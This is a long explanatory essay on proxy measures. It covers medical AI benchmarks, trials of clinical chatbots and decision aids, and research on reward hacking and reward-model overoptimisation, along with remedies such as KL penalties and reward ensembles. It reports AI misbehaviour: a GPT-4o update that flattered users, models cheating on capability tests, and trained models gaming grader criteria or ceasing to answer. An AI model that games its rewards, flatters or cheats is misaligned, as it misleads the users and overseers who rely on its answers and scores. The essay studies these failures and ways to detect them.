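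The workers achieved this by directing investigations towards children at greater risk of harm, regardless of their scores, and by examining other information about the case more closely. One team's notes list scores of 8, 2 and 1, followed by the family's use of a crisis centre and the support the family might need. When Grimon and Mills simulated decisions by the algorithm alone, the results were worse for both safety and equity than when workers used the algorithm. The trial therefore supports giving workers the score, but it doesn't prove that the score measures danger accurately or that an agency could safely automate the decision.

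### What each field can check

Hospitals have far better measures of the underlying condition. Vital signs and blood tests show organs failing whether or not anyone has suspected sepsis, and experienced doctors can review a patient's whole record afterwards. Such reviews are slow, so large evaluations use orders for cultures and antibiotics instead. But researchers could estimate how many cases both the doctors and the model missed by reviewing a random sample of patients who never received antibiotics.

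No test of that kind exists for neglect. Hospital records include children whose injuries are serious enough to need treatment, if someone brings them in. The protocol of the agency in the *Better Together* trial also covers shutting a child in a room, constant yelling and caregivers who show little attachment, which may never lead to a hospital visit. An algorithm could prevent more broken bones while becoming worse at finding neglected children, and injury data alone wouldn't show this.

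Child-welfare researchers have nevertheless gone further in testing whether a tool helps the people it is meant to protect. They used random assignment, although their measure of harm was narrow. The large evaluations of Epic's revised model have much richer patient data, but they measured how well the model predicts sepsis. Both Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues say that researchers still need to study whether its alerts improve patients' outcomes.

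## Exam and benchmark scores of medical chatbots

Epic's model predicts one illness, but people ask chatbots about everything from rashes to chest pain. No hospital record shows whether the chatbots' answers were good, so researchers have tested them on the exams that doctors take. MedQA, a standard medical benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for comparing AI systems), uses multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam.

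Vals AI's *MedQA*, a results page from a company that tests AI models, gives an example question. A 27-year-old woman has a genetic disease caused by a mutation in a chloride transporter. She has had chronic bronchitis, and her brother has similar infections and is infertile. The candidate must choose the complication of a vitamin deficiency that she is most likely to have. This requires recognising cystic fibrosis, knowing that it hampers the absorption of fat and fat-soluble vitamins, and remembering that one of these, vitamin K, helps blood to clot. The correct answer is a test result showing that her blood clots slowly.

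Answering a multiple-choice medical exam question takes medical knowledge, and a chatbot without it would give poor advice. But people often take a high score as evidence that a chatbot gives patients or doctors good help, which is a much bigger claim. The question's writer has already picked out the relevant facts and included the right answer among the options. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) contrasts the complete histories in these questions with a real patient, who may be frightened and "only half able to say what is wrong". Human candidates have also spent years seeing patients under supervision, so the exam is only one of several checks on doctors.

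### Scores near the maximum

In April 2026 OpenAI's o1, the oldest model in the top ten, led Vals AI's ranking with 96.52%. GPT 5.1 followed with 96.38% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37%. The gap between first and third place amounts to three questions in 2,000.

Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated, meaning they are too close to the maximum to separate the best models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* also lists the benchmark as saturated. The test still distinguishes strong models from weak ones (the much older GPT 3.5 scored 58%), but it hardly helps a hospital choose among the leading models. Other exams have the same problem. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's licensing exam, and chance could explain the differences between them.

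Some scores also reflect things other than medical knowledge. The MedQA questions have been public since 2020, so developers may have trained their models on them. Command R+, at the bottom of the ranking, scored 2.65%, far below what guessing would score, probably because it sometimes left out the letter of its chosen answer.

### When people use the chatbots

In February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues published a randomised study of whether chatbots help members of the public. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), doctors wrote medical scenarios, such as one about a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, for example whether to see a GP or go to hospital.

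Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, describes an experiment with ten scenarios and 1,298 participants in Britain. Some participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R, while a control group used their usual sources, such as a web search or the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
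|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure.

The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely to find out where information was lost. About half of the mistakes seemed to come from users leaving out details. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones.

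Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and a bad headache, which were signs of bleeding around the brain. The one who wrote "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital, while the one who wrote "terrible" was told to lie down in a dark room.

The chatbots' replies also often mixed good and bad suggestions, and people couldn't tell which were which. So even when a chatbot named the right condition, the user could still choose the wrong one.

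Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time (second row of the table), so complete information from users would not have solved the problem. Danielle Bitterman of Mass General Brigham, who studies how patients use AI, suggested that models learn mostly from textbooks and case reports and have little training in judging urgency. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way researchers pose such questions affects how often chatbots seem to fail, so the test itself may explain some of the errors.

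OpenAI replied that it had phased out the model in the study and that newer ones were significantly better at health questions. It said current ChatGPT models ask a follow-up question about six times as often, which might have helped the participant with the gallstones scenario. These figures come from OpenAI's internal data, not from a repeat of the trial. More questions will help only if people can answer them usefully and act on the advice. The Oxford team plans similar studies in other countries and over time.

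The participants were also acting out somebody else's illness. Ethan Goh of Stanford pointed out that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. They might give a better description of a pain they feel than of one they have read about, or they might leave more out because they are afraid.

The study shows that a model's high score when tested alone is a poor guide to how well people do when they use it. It tested one generation of models at one time, so it is not yet evidence of divergence. To show divergence, researchers would have to repeat the study with newer models and find that exam scores had risen while people's decisions had not improved.

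### Removing the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether models work out the answers to exam questions or recognise them. They took 100 MedQA questions, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. Six models answered both versions of these questions.

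| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 43% |

The other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. (The paper's text and table disagree about which of them lost how much.)

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. But removing the correct option makes the task different. In the original cystic fibrosis question, someone who vaguely remembers that the disease affects clotting can pick that option as the best of the four. Without it, they have to be sure that the other three are wrong. One of the three is damage to the cornea, which is hard to rule out because cystic fibrosis can also cause a shortage of vitamin A, which harms the eyes.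 Doctors might well score lower on the new version too, but the study didn't test any.

The drops in score are good evidence that the original scores depended partly on having the right answer in the list, which a patient at home can't provide. They are weaker evidence about the models' reasoning, because partial knowledge would produce a similar drop. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason at length before answering, had the smallest drops. The researchers ran the test in early 2025 on a small set of questions, so it is weak evidence about the models people use now.

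### Marking a conversation: HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, scores written replies instead of multiple-choice answers. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had worked in 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 health conversations. The chatbot being tested writes the next reply in each conversation. Physicians wrote criteria for what a good reply to each conversation should include or avoid, and each criterion carries positive or negative points. A second AI model decides which criteria the reply meets. The score is the reply's total points divided by the maximum possible.

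Suppose someone writes that they have a terrible headache and a stiff neck. The criteria and replies below are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises going to hospital | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that the cause could be bleeding around the brain | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks how suddenly the headache began | +5 | No | Yes |
| Suggests waiting to see whether it improves | −8 | No | Yes |

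The maximum is 20 points. Reply A, which sends the person straight to hospital, scores 15/20, or 75%. Reply B earns all 20 points but loses 8 for suggesting an hour's rest first, so it scores 12/20, or 60%. If the grader overlooks the advice to wait, reply B scores 100%, which is higher than the safer reply A.

HealthBench is closer than MedQA to what people do with chatbots, and it can penalise dangerous advice. It also left models more room to improve. OpenAI reported in *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) that its models' scores had doubled between GPT-4o and o3. Averages can hide bad replies, though, and scores fell by about a third when researchers measured worst-case performance. The conversations are also written in advance, so the benchmark can't show whether a person would understand or follow the reply.

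### How reliable the grader is

Researchers measure a grader's accuracy by comparing its decisions with physicians' decisions. The usual measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to two groups of criteria, those a reply met and those it didn't. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that also uses macro-F1, explains that this weighting makes the score less sensitive than simple agreement to an imbalance between the groups. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

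*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, checked AI graders on 52 of the original conversations. The graders agreed with physicians almost as closely as physicians agreed with one another (0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728). The physicians' figure also means that they often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion.

All nine graders the researchers tested were stricter than the physicians on the Japanese replies. A grader that is equally strict with every model lowers all the scores but doesn't change the ranking, just as the ranking stayed the same when every patient in the clinic example added 2 to their score. Errors that favour one style of reply are more serious, because averaging over thousands of conversations doesn't remove them.

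Researchers can look for such errors by changing the grader. *Health-SCORE* (2026) repeated an evaluation with o3 in place of GPT-4.1 and reached the same conclusions. That rules out an error specific to one grader, but two AI models can make the same mistake. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the criteria made AI judges agree more with each other but not more with people.

### Training a model on the criteria

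Developers can also use such criteria to train a model, by rewarding replies that the grader scores highly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this way on about 12,500 medical questions, once with a weak grader and once with a stronger one. A panel of three more capable AI models checked the graders' decisions but played no part in the training.

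| | Weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) | Stronger grader (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria wrongly credited before training | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293, partway through training | 0.316, at the end |

With the weak grader, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores levelled off. The HealthBench score peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain, which is overoptimisation. The researchers could use HealthBench to detect this because they hadn't trained the model on it.

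The weak grader's mistakes were mostly giving credit when a reply met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a point without stating it, or only touched on the right topic. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistake, but about a seventh as many.

AI judges who used the criteria preferred the model trained with the stronger grader, but those asked only about overall quality preferred the original model. The trained model's replies were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Every criterion in these datasets added to the score, so the model could gain by including more claims, and no criterion penalized false ones. Likewise, if the last row of the headache example were removed, even a perfect grader would give reply B full marks. All the judges were AI models, so doctors would need to confirm that the original model's replies were better.

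### Chatbots with real patients

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that recent models can match or outperform clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, but that most of the studies used simulated cases. A few studies have now involved patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur et al., 2026) describes a test of Google's AMIE, which interviewed people before their urgent-care appointments and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician. Safety supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one, and patients were highly satisfied. But every patient used AMIE, so the study can't show whether it improved anyone's health.

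The best evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes as they type. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for optional advice, and red for a serious concern that the officer must read before continuing.

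*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the AI assistant. Independent physicians read a sample of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Grading the notes with GPT-4.1 instead gave larger reductions, of 19% and 22%. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

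During the study, the share of visits in the AI group that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers were improving their practice. It could also be mild measure fixation, if officers had learned what to write to avoid the alert.

### The randomised trial in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged from events such as death or symptoms that hadn't cleared up.

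| Outcome | Result with the assistant |
|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | No significant difference (2.2%, compared with 2.0% without it) |
| Death or hospitalisation | No significant difference (14 patients, compared with 17) |
| Appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes | Improved |
| Completeness of the notes | Improved |
| Correct use of antibiotics | No significant difference |
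| Diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure | No significant difference |
| Patient satisfaction | No significant difference |
| Spending on antibiotics | About $0.15 less per patient |

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant, yet the table shows slightly more failures with the assistant. The 23% is a reduction in the odds of failure after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers. The adjustment mattered because some clinics made up a larger share of one group than the other. One supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of the others. If failures were more common at such clinics for other reasons, the raw totals would make the assistant look worse than it was. The adjusted estimate is the better guide, but its confidence interval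 runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

The assistant may have helped patients too little for this trial to detect. Only about 2% had a treatment failure, so there were few failures to prevent, and two weeks is too short to see some benefits. One officer told WEMU that she had thought a baby had a cold until an alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest and find a probable heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Finding the defect could matter a great deal to the child without changing how he felt two weeks later.

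Alternatively, the assistant may have improved the notes more than the care. It flags what is missing from the officers' notes, and the reviewers judged quality from those same notes. Antibiotic use and blood-pressure treatment did not improve, which fits this explanation. The lower spending on antibiotics is some evidence that the officers' decisions also changed, but the researchers looked for that difference only after the trial.

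GPT-4o was also in the Oxford study, where chatbots didn't help the public. The studies measured different things, but a clinical officer knows which symptoms to ask about and record, and can reject a bad suggestion.

That second safeguard is imperfect. Reviewers in the Kenyan trial rated about 4% of the advice in 1,000 red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* cites a separate safety study in 16 Kenyan clinics that found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians followed them at least partly in 59% of those cases, although follow-up found no harm to patients. Agweyu and colleagues also found no sign of harm in the trial, but the trial was too small to rule out rare injuries.

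Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference in treatment failures would take about 139,000 people, roughly 14 times as many as enrolled. The team decided not to extend the trial.

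## AI systems trained on a substitute reward

Mahmoud and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a system on medical criteria. In this method, the system tries an action and receives a number called the reward, and a training program makes the system more likely to repeat actions that scored well. After thousands of rounds, the system may be very good at earning the reward but no better at what its designers wanted.

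Designers usually can't compute the result they want, such as a healthy patient or a good answer, so they train AI systems on a proxy reward instead. Researchers call the intended result the true reward. Studying how the two diverge requires computing both, so much of the evidence comes from simulations.

### Insulin for a simulated patient

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained programs to give insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, each program received the patient's glucose readings and insulin doses from the previous four hours and chose the next dose. Insulin lowers blood glucose, but too much can cause a medical emergency.

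The proxy reward was based on a standard measure of the risk from abnormal glucose levels. The true reward was the patient's expected costs, including insulin and hospital visits. The researchers had in mind a patient with little money, who might prefer the cheapest treatment to the safest.

Larger neural networks reduced the risk more than smaller ones, but they gave more insulin. With insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, treatment by the larger networks cost more overall. For example, if a larger network gives 20 extra units a day and this prevents one emergency visit a year, the extra insulin costs $2,336 a year and the patient pays $986 more overall.

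Many patients would gladly pay that to avoid an emergency, so cost is an odd choice of true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reversed the two, so that the proxy reward favours saving money and the true reward is the patient's health. Under either arrangement, the program neglects whatever the proxy leaves out.

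Pan and colleagues tested nine proxy rewards in four simulations. With five of the proxies, more capable programs got a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. In a traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which raised the average speed but left its passengers stuck. In an insulin simulation, the true reward fell without a sudden change in behaviour.

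Greater capability did not always do harm. In a video game where the true reward was points but the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, larger networks survived longer and also scored more points.

### Learning the reward from people's choices

Nobody can write a formula for a good chatbot reply, so developers use people's preferences:

1. They start with a model that can already write passable replies.
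2. People compare pairs of replies to the same question and choose the better one.
3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred replies higher scores.
4. The first model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring replies more likely. This step repeats many times.

The difference between two scores usually represents how likely people are to prefer one reply to the other:

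chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points means 95%.

Developers can also leave the first model unchanged, have it write n replies and use the one that the reward model scores highest. This method, called best-of-n, makes it easy to see how choosing high scores favors replies that the reward model overrates.

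Suppose one reply in 100 is excellent, with a quality of 3, and the rest have a quality of 0. The reward model scores almost every reply correctly, but one in 10,000, good or bad, contains wording that makes the model give it a 10. A test on 1,000 replies would probably miss this fault.

| Replies to choose from | Average score of the chosen reply | Average quality of the chosen reply |
|---|---|---|
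| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 3.67 | 2.72 |
| 10,000 | 7.42 | 1.12 |
| 100,000 | 10.00 | 0.03 |

Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set mostly finds excellent replies at first. As the set keeps growing, it mostly finds replies that the reward model overrates, so the score keeps rising while quality falls. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect because it makes any high-scoring reply more likely, including those the reward model overrates.

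### Measuring the peak

Researchers had often seen overoptimisation in language models but had not measured it carefully, because that takes a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model. They used it to label the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. Finally, they optimised replies for a proxy's score and scored the results with the gold model.

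They measured how far the replies had moved from the original model's using the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same replies. It is zero if the models are identical. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, where ln is the natural logarithm. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the average gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

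reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Roughly, α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's mistakes cancel the gain. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero:

d at the peak = α / 2β

gold score at the peak = α² / 4β

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2. The KL divergence is then 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 replies.

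| Replies to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, someone would have to choose from about 24 million replies to lose the whole gain. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is 1.36, at d = 2.72.

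The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before it did harm. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. When the model that wrote the replies was larger, it started out better and gained less from optimisation, but overoptimised by about the same amount.

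The gold model is itself a stand-in for people. One example uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 replies was "A sponge", which is correct, and the gold model gave it 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a wrong answer about potholes, and the gold model gave it 0.55. The formulas therefore describe how one model's scores diverge from another's, not any further gap between the gold model and what people want.

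### When further training is useless or harmful

The fault in the example reward model did damage because it was large. If the faulty replies scored 2 instead of 10, an excellent reply would outscore them. Average quality would then rise to almost 3 and stay there, even though the faults would be just as common.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that optimising a proxy further can do harm when its errors are heavy-tailed. They call this the strong form of Goodhart's law. In the weak form, optimising the proxy too far is useless but not harmful. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the same question for reward models. If the errors are unrelated to quality and have light tails, meaning that huge errors are extremely rare, true quality can keep improving as optimisation continues. If the tails are heavy enough, the highest scores come almost entirely from errors,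 and quality falls back to where it started.

The last row of the first table shows this: choosing from 100,000 replies is no better than taking the first one, and much worse than choosing from 1,000. The outcome would be worse if errors were more common in bad replies. If every faulty reply were dangerous, with a quality of −3, the average in that row would be about −3. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case, in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low.

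Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests the errors were too. But errors probably depend on quality, and in that case light tails aren't enough. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, bell-shaped errors could never have made their gold score fall. They think it fell mainly because optimisation produced replies unlike those the proxy had learned from, which is Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant.

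### Flattery, cheating and missing answers

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. It believed that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, the model had done well in OpenAI's usual tests and users in a small trial had liked it, but some expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

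Users' ratings are human judgments, so replacing a reward model with people wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. Someone who wants to stop taking a medicine may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agrees.

Some models also cheat on tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In June 2026 its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. A capability score can therefore depend heavily on what counts as success, though these estimates don't show that the training reward caused the cheating.

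Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately trained the model Qwen3-8B on a bad proxy reward. They asked it yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer. During training, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

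Because the true reward stayed flat, the result looks milder than it was. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Sahoo and Shenk report for 320 test questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 160 | 23 |
| Wrong answers | 128 | 12 |
| No answer in the required form | 32 | 285 |
| Average true reward | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The model almost stopped answering, and the share of correct answers fell from 50% to 7%. The average true reward barely changed because a missing answer scores 0, so the true reward was also a poor proxy for how useful the model was to someone who needed an answer.

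Sahoo and Shenk argue that the reward made it optimal not to answer. But adding "Answer: Yes" to the end of a long reply would barely have lowered the reward. It seems more likely that the model ran out of room before it could answer, because replies were capped at 256 tokens (short pieces of text) and the reward encouraged longer ones. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations without testing the model under a higher limit. The model had also started at chance, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether such training destroys legal skill.

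### Staying close to a trusted system

The standard safeguard is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the trained model moves away from the original one, usually in proportion to the KL divergence between them. A developer can apply this penalty without knowing the true reward, but has to assume that the proxy is reliable near the original model.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

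Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can fail when errors in the reward have heavy tails. Suppose one reply in ten million wrongly scores a million points. If training makes that reply appear once in 10,000 replies, the average reward rises by about 100, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0006. The penalty barely increases, and the other 9,999 replies are no better than before.

They also searched one real reward model for text with an unusually high score. The best they found scored about 1.9 points above average, but the original chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. Writing it 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 and the KL divergence by more than 13. The penalty would have easily prevented this exploit, though a better search might have found a more rewarding one.

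The usual penalty compares the actions that two systems would take in the same situation. In the insulin simulation, a program that saves money by giving slightly less insulin each time stays close to the trusted program by that measure, even though the small reductions add up and push glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing how often each combination of situation and action occurs, which also penalises unusual glucose levels. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence (χ²), which penalises rare situations much more heavily than the KL divergence does.

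They prove a minimum improvement in the true reward, with improvements measured in standard deviations under the trusted program:

true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the trusted program. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 1.5. If χ² is 1, the true reward must improve by at least (1.5 − 0.6) / 0.8, or about 1.1. If χ² is 9, the lower bound is about −0.4, so the true reward may have fallen.

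The table gives their results for the insulin simulation, with cost as the proxy and health as the true reward.

| Program | Health score in thousands (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Trusted program | −72.6 |
| Trained on cost, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Trained on cost, KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Trained on cost, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 |
| Trained directly on health | −43.4 |

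The usual penalty prevented the disaster but didn't improve on the trusted program. The new penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement that came from training directly on health. It did less well in a pandemic simulation, where the best penalty achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. For chatbots that give a single reply, comparing situations adds nothing, and χ² scored only slightly higher than KL (16.94 versus 16.81, from a starting score of 16.37).

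These results are for the best penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, and identifying it requires the true reward. The theory suggests a strength that depends on r, which a hospital could estimate by asking doctors to judge a sample of the trusted program's decisions. This is much easier than judging every decision during training.

### Using several reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust a high score only if the models agree. Suppose three models each give an excellent reply a 3, while a faulty reply gets 10 from one model and 0 from the others. The faulty reply has the higher average (3.3), but the excellent reply ranks higher if the developer uses each reply's lowest score.

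Using the lowest score from several reward models doesn't require the true reward during training, but it works only if the models make different mistakes. Reward models trained on the same comparisons may all favour long replies, for example, and then using the lowest score won't help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites two studies of the method. One found that it helps, and the other found that it reduces the problem without eliminating it. To find mistakes that all the models share, developers still need people to check some of the highest-scoring replies.

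### Stopping early and tracking the correlation

Developers can also stop training before quality falls. Gao and colleagues could see when quality peaked because they had the gold model's scores. A developer who sees only the proxy reward cannot see this peak, because the proxy usually keeps rising.

Aouad and colleagues studied how the best point to stop optimizing depends on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. In their theory, the optimal KL divergence grows with the logarithm of that number, and the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would therefore roughly double the optimal divergence and raise the gain by about 40%.

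In experiments with a larger gold model, this square-root formula fitted much better than one in which the gain grew in proportion to the data, but for the smallest proxy model the plain logarithm fitted about as well. The theory depends on how far comparisons for one question help with others, which is hard to know in practice. It therefore predicts how the stopping point should change as developers collect more data, but not where it is. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested it with human preferences.

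In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. The proxy reward alone doesn't reveal that point, but developers can look for it during training by regularly asking people to judge new replies. Maier, Maier and David also argue that the harmful form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. That is harder to establish because it depends on errors that researchers have measured in only a few models.

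Developers can also use those judgments to train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers split the same distance d into k rounds and retrain the reward model each time, the final gold score rises by β × d × ln k. With β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, four rounds would add about 1.9 to the earlier peak of 1.36. Gao and colleagues did not test this result, which they derived from their formula by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round.

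Sahoo and Shenk tracked the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over recent replies. It stayed around zero for most of the legal experiment, which would have been a good reason to stop. But calculating the correlation requires the true reward for a sample of replies throughout training.

Pan and colleagues found that training could lower the true reward even while it remained strongly correlated with the proxy reward. Correlation measures whether cases with a higher proxy reward also tend to have a higher true reward, so a fall that affects every case may not change it. For example, if a new insulin program makes every patient's treatment $500 more expensive, the true reward falls but the correlation stays the same.

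## Ways to detect that a proxy has come apart from the condition

A developer who sees only the reward can't tell when a chatbot's answers have stopped improving, and a health ministry that sees only waiting times can't tell whether patients are better off. They need a second, independent measure of the condition that the people under scrutiny don't control, such as a count of deaths, a doctor's review of some records, or a blood test. These checks are slow or expensive, so the practical problem is doing enough of them with limited time and money, whether before adopting a proxy, while using it, or at least once something looks wrong.

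### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogate endpoints. A marker qualifies if testing whether a treatment affects the marker is also a valid test of whether it affects the clinical endpoint. Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues (2010), in *A Unified Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints*, list the four criteria he derived from this definition:

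1. The treatment affects the marker.
2. The treatment affects the clinical endpoint.
3. The marker is related to the clinical endpoint.
4. The marker captures the treatment's full effect on the clinical endpoint.

The fourth is the hardest to meet. If it holds, treated and untreated patients with the same marker value should do equally well. As a marker, extra heartbeats would have failed this test in CAST, because patients on the drugs had fewer of them and still died more often. But researchers could learn this only by counting deaths in the kind of trial that a surrogate endpoint is supposed to replace.

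Suppose a drug lowers a marker by 10 units and deaths by 4 percentage points. Among patients on the same treatment, each unit less of the marker goes with 0.3 percentage points fewer deaths. The part of the benefit that the marker doesn't capture is:

4 − 10 × 0.3 = 1 percentage point

So the marker accounts for three of the four points, or 75%, which statisticians call the proportion explained. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin introduced this measure because of a problem with how researchers usually check the fourth criterion. They test whether the leftover effect is statistically significant, and a small trial may be unable to detect an effect that is really there. A poor marker can therefore pass in a small trial even though it might fail in a large one.

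The proportion explained is also unstable, because its denominator is the drug's total effect. If deaths had fallen by 6 points instead of 4, the same marker would account for only 50% of the benefit, and if they had fallen by 3.2 points, it would account for 94%. Many trials aren't precise enough to distinguish between these results.

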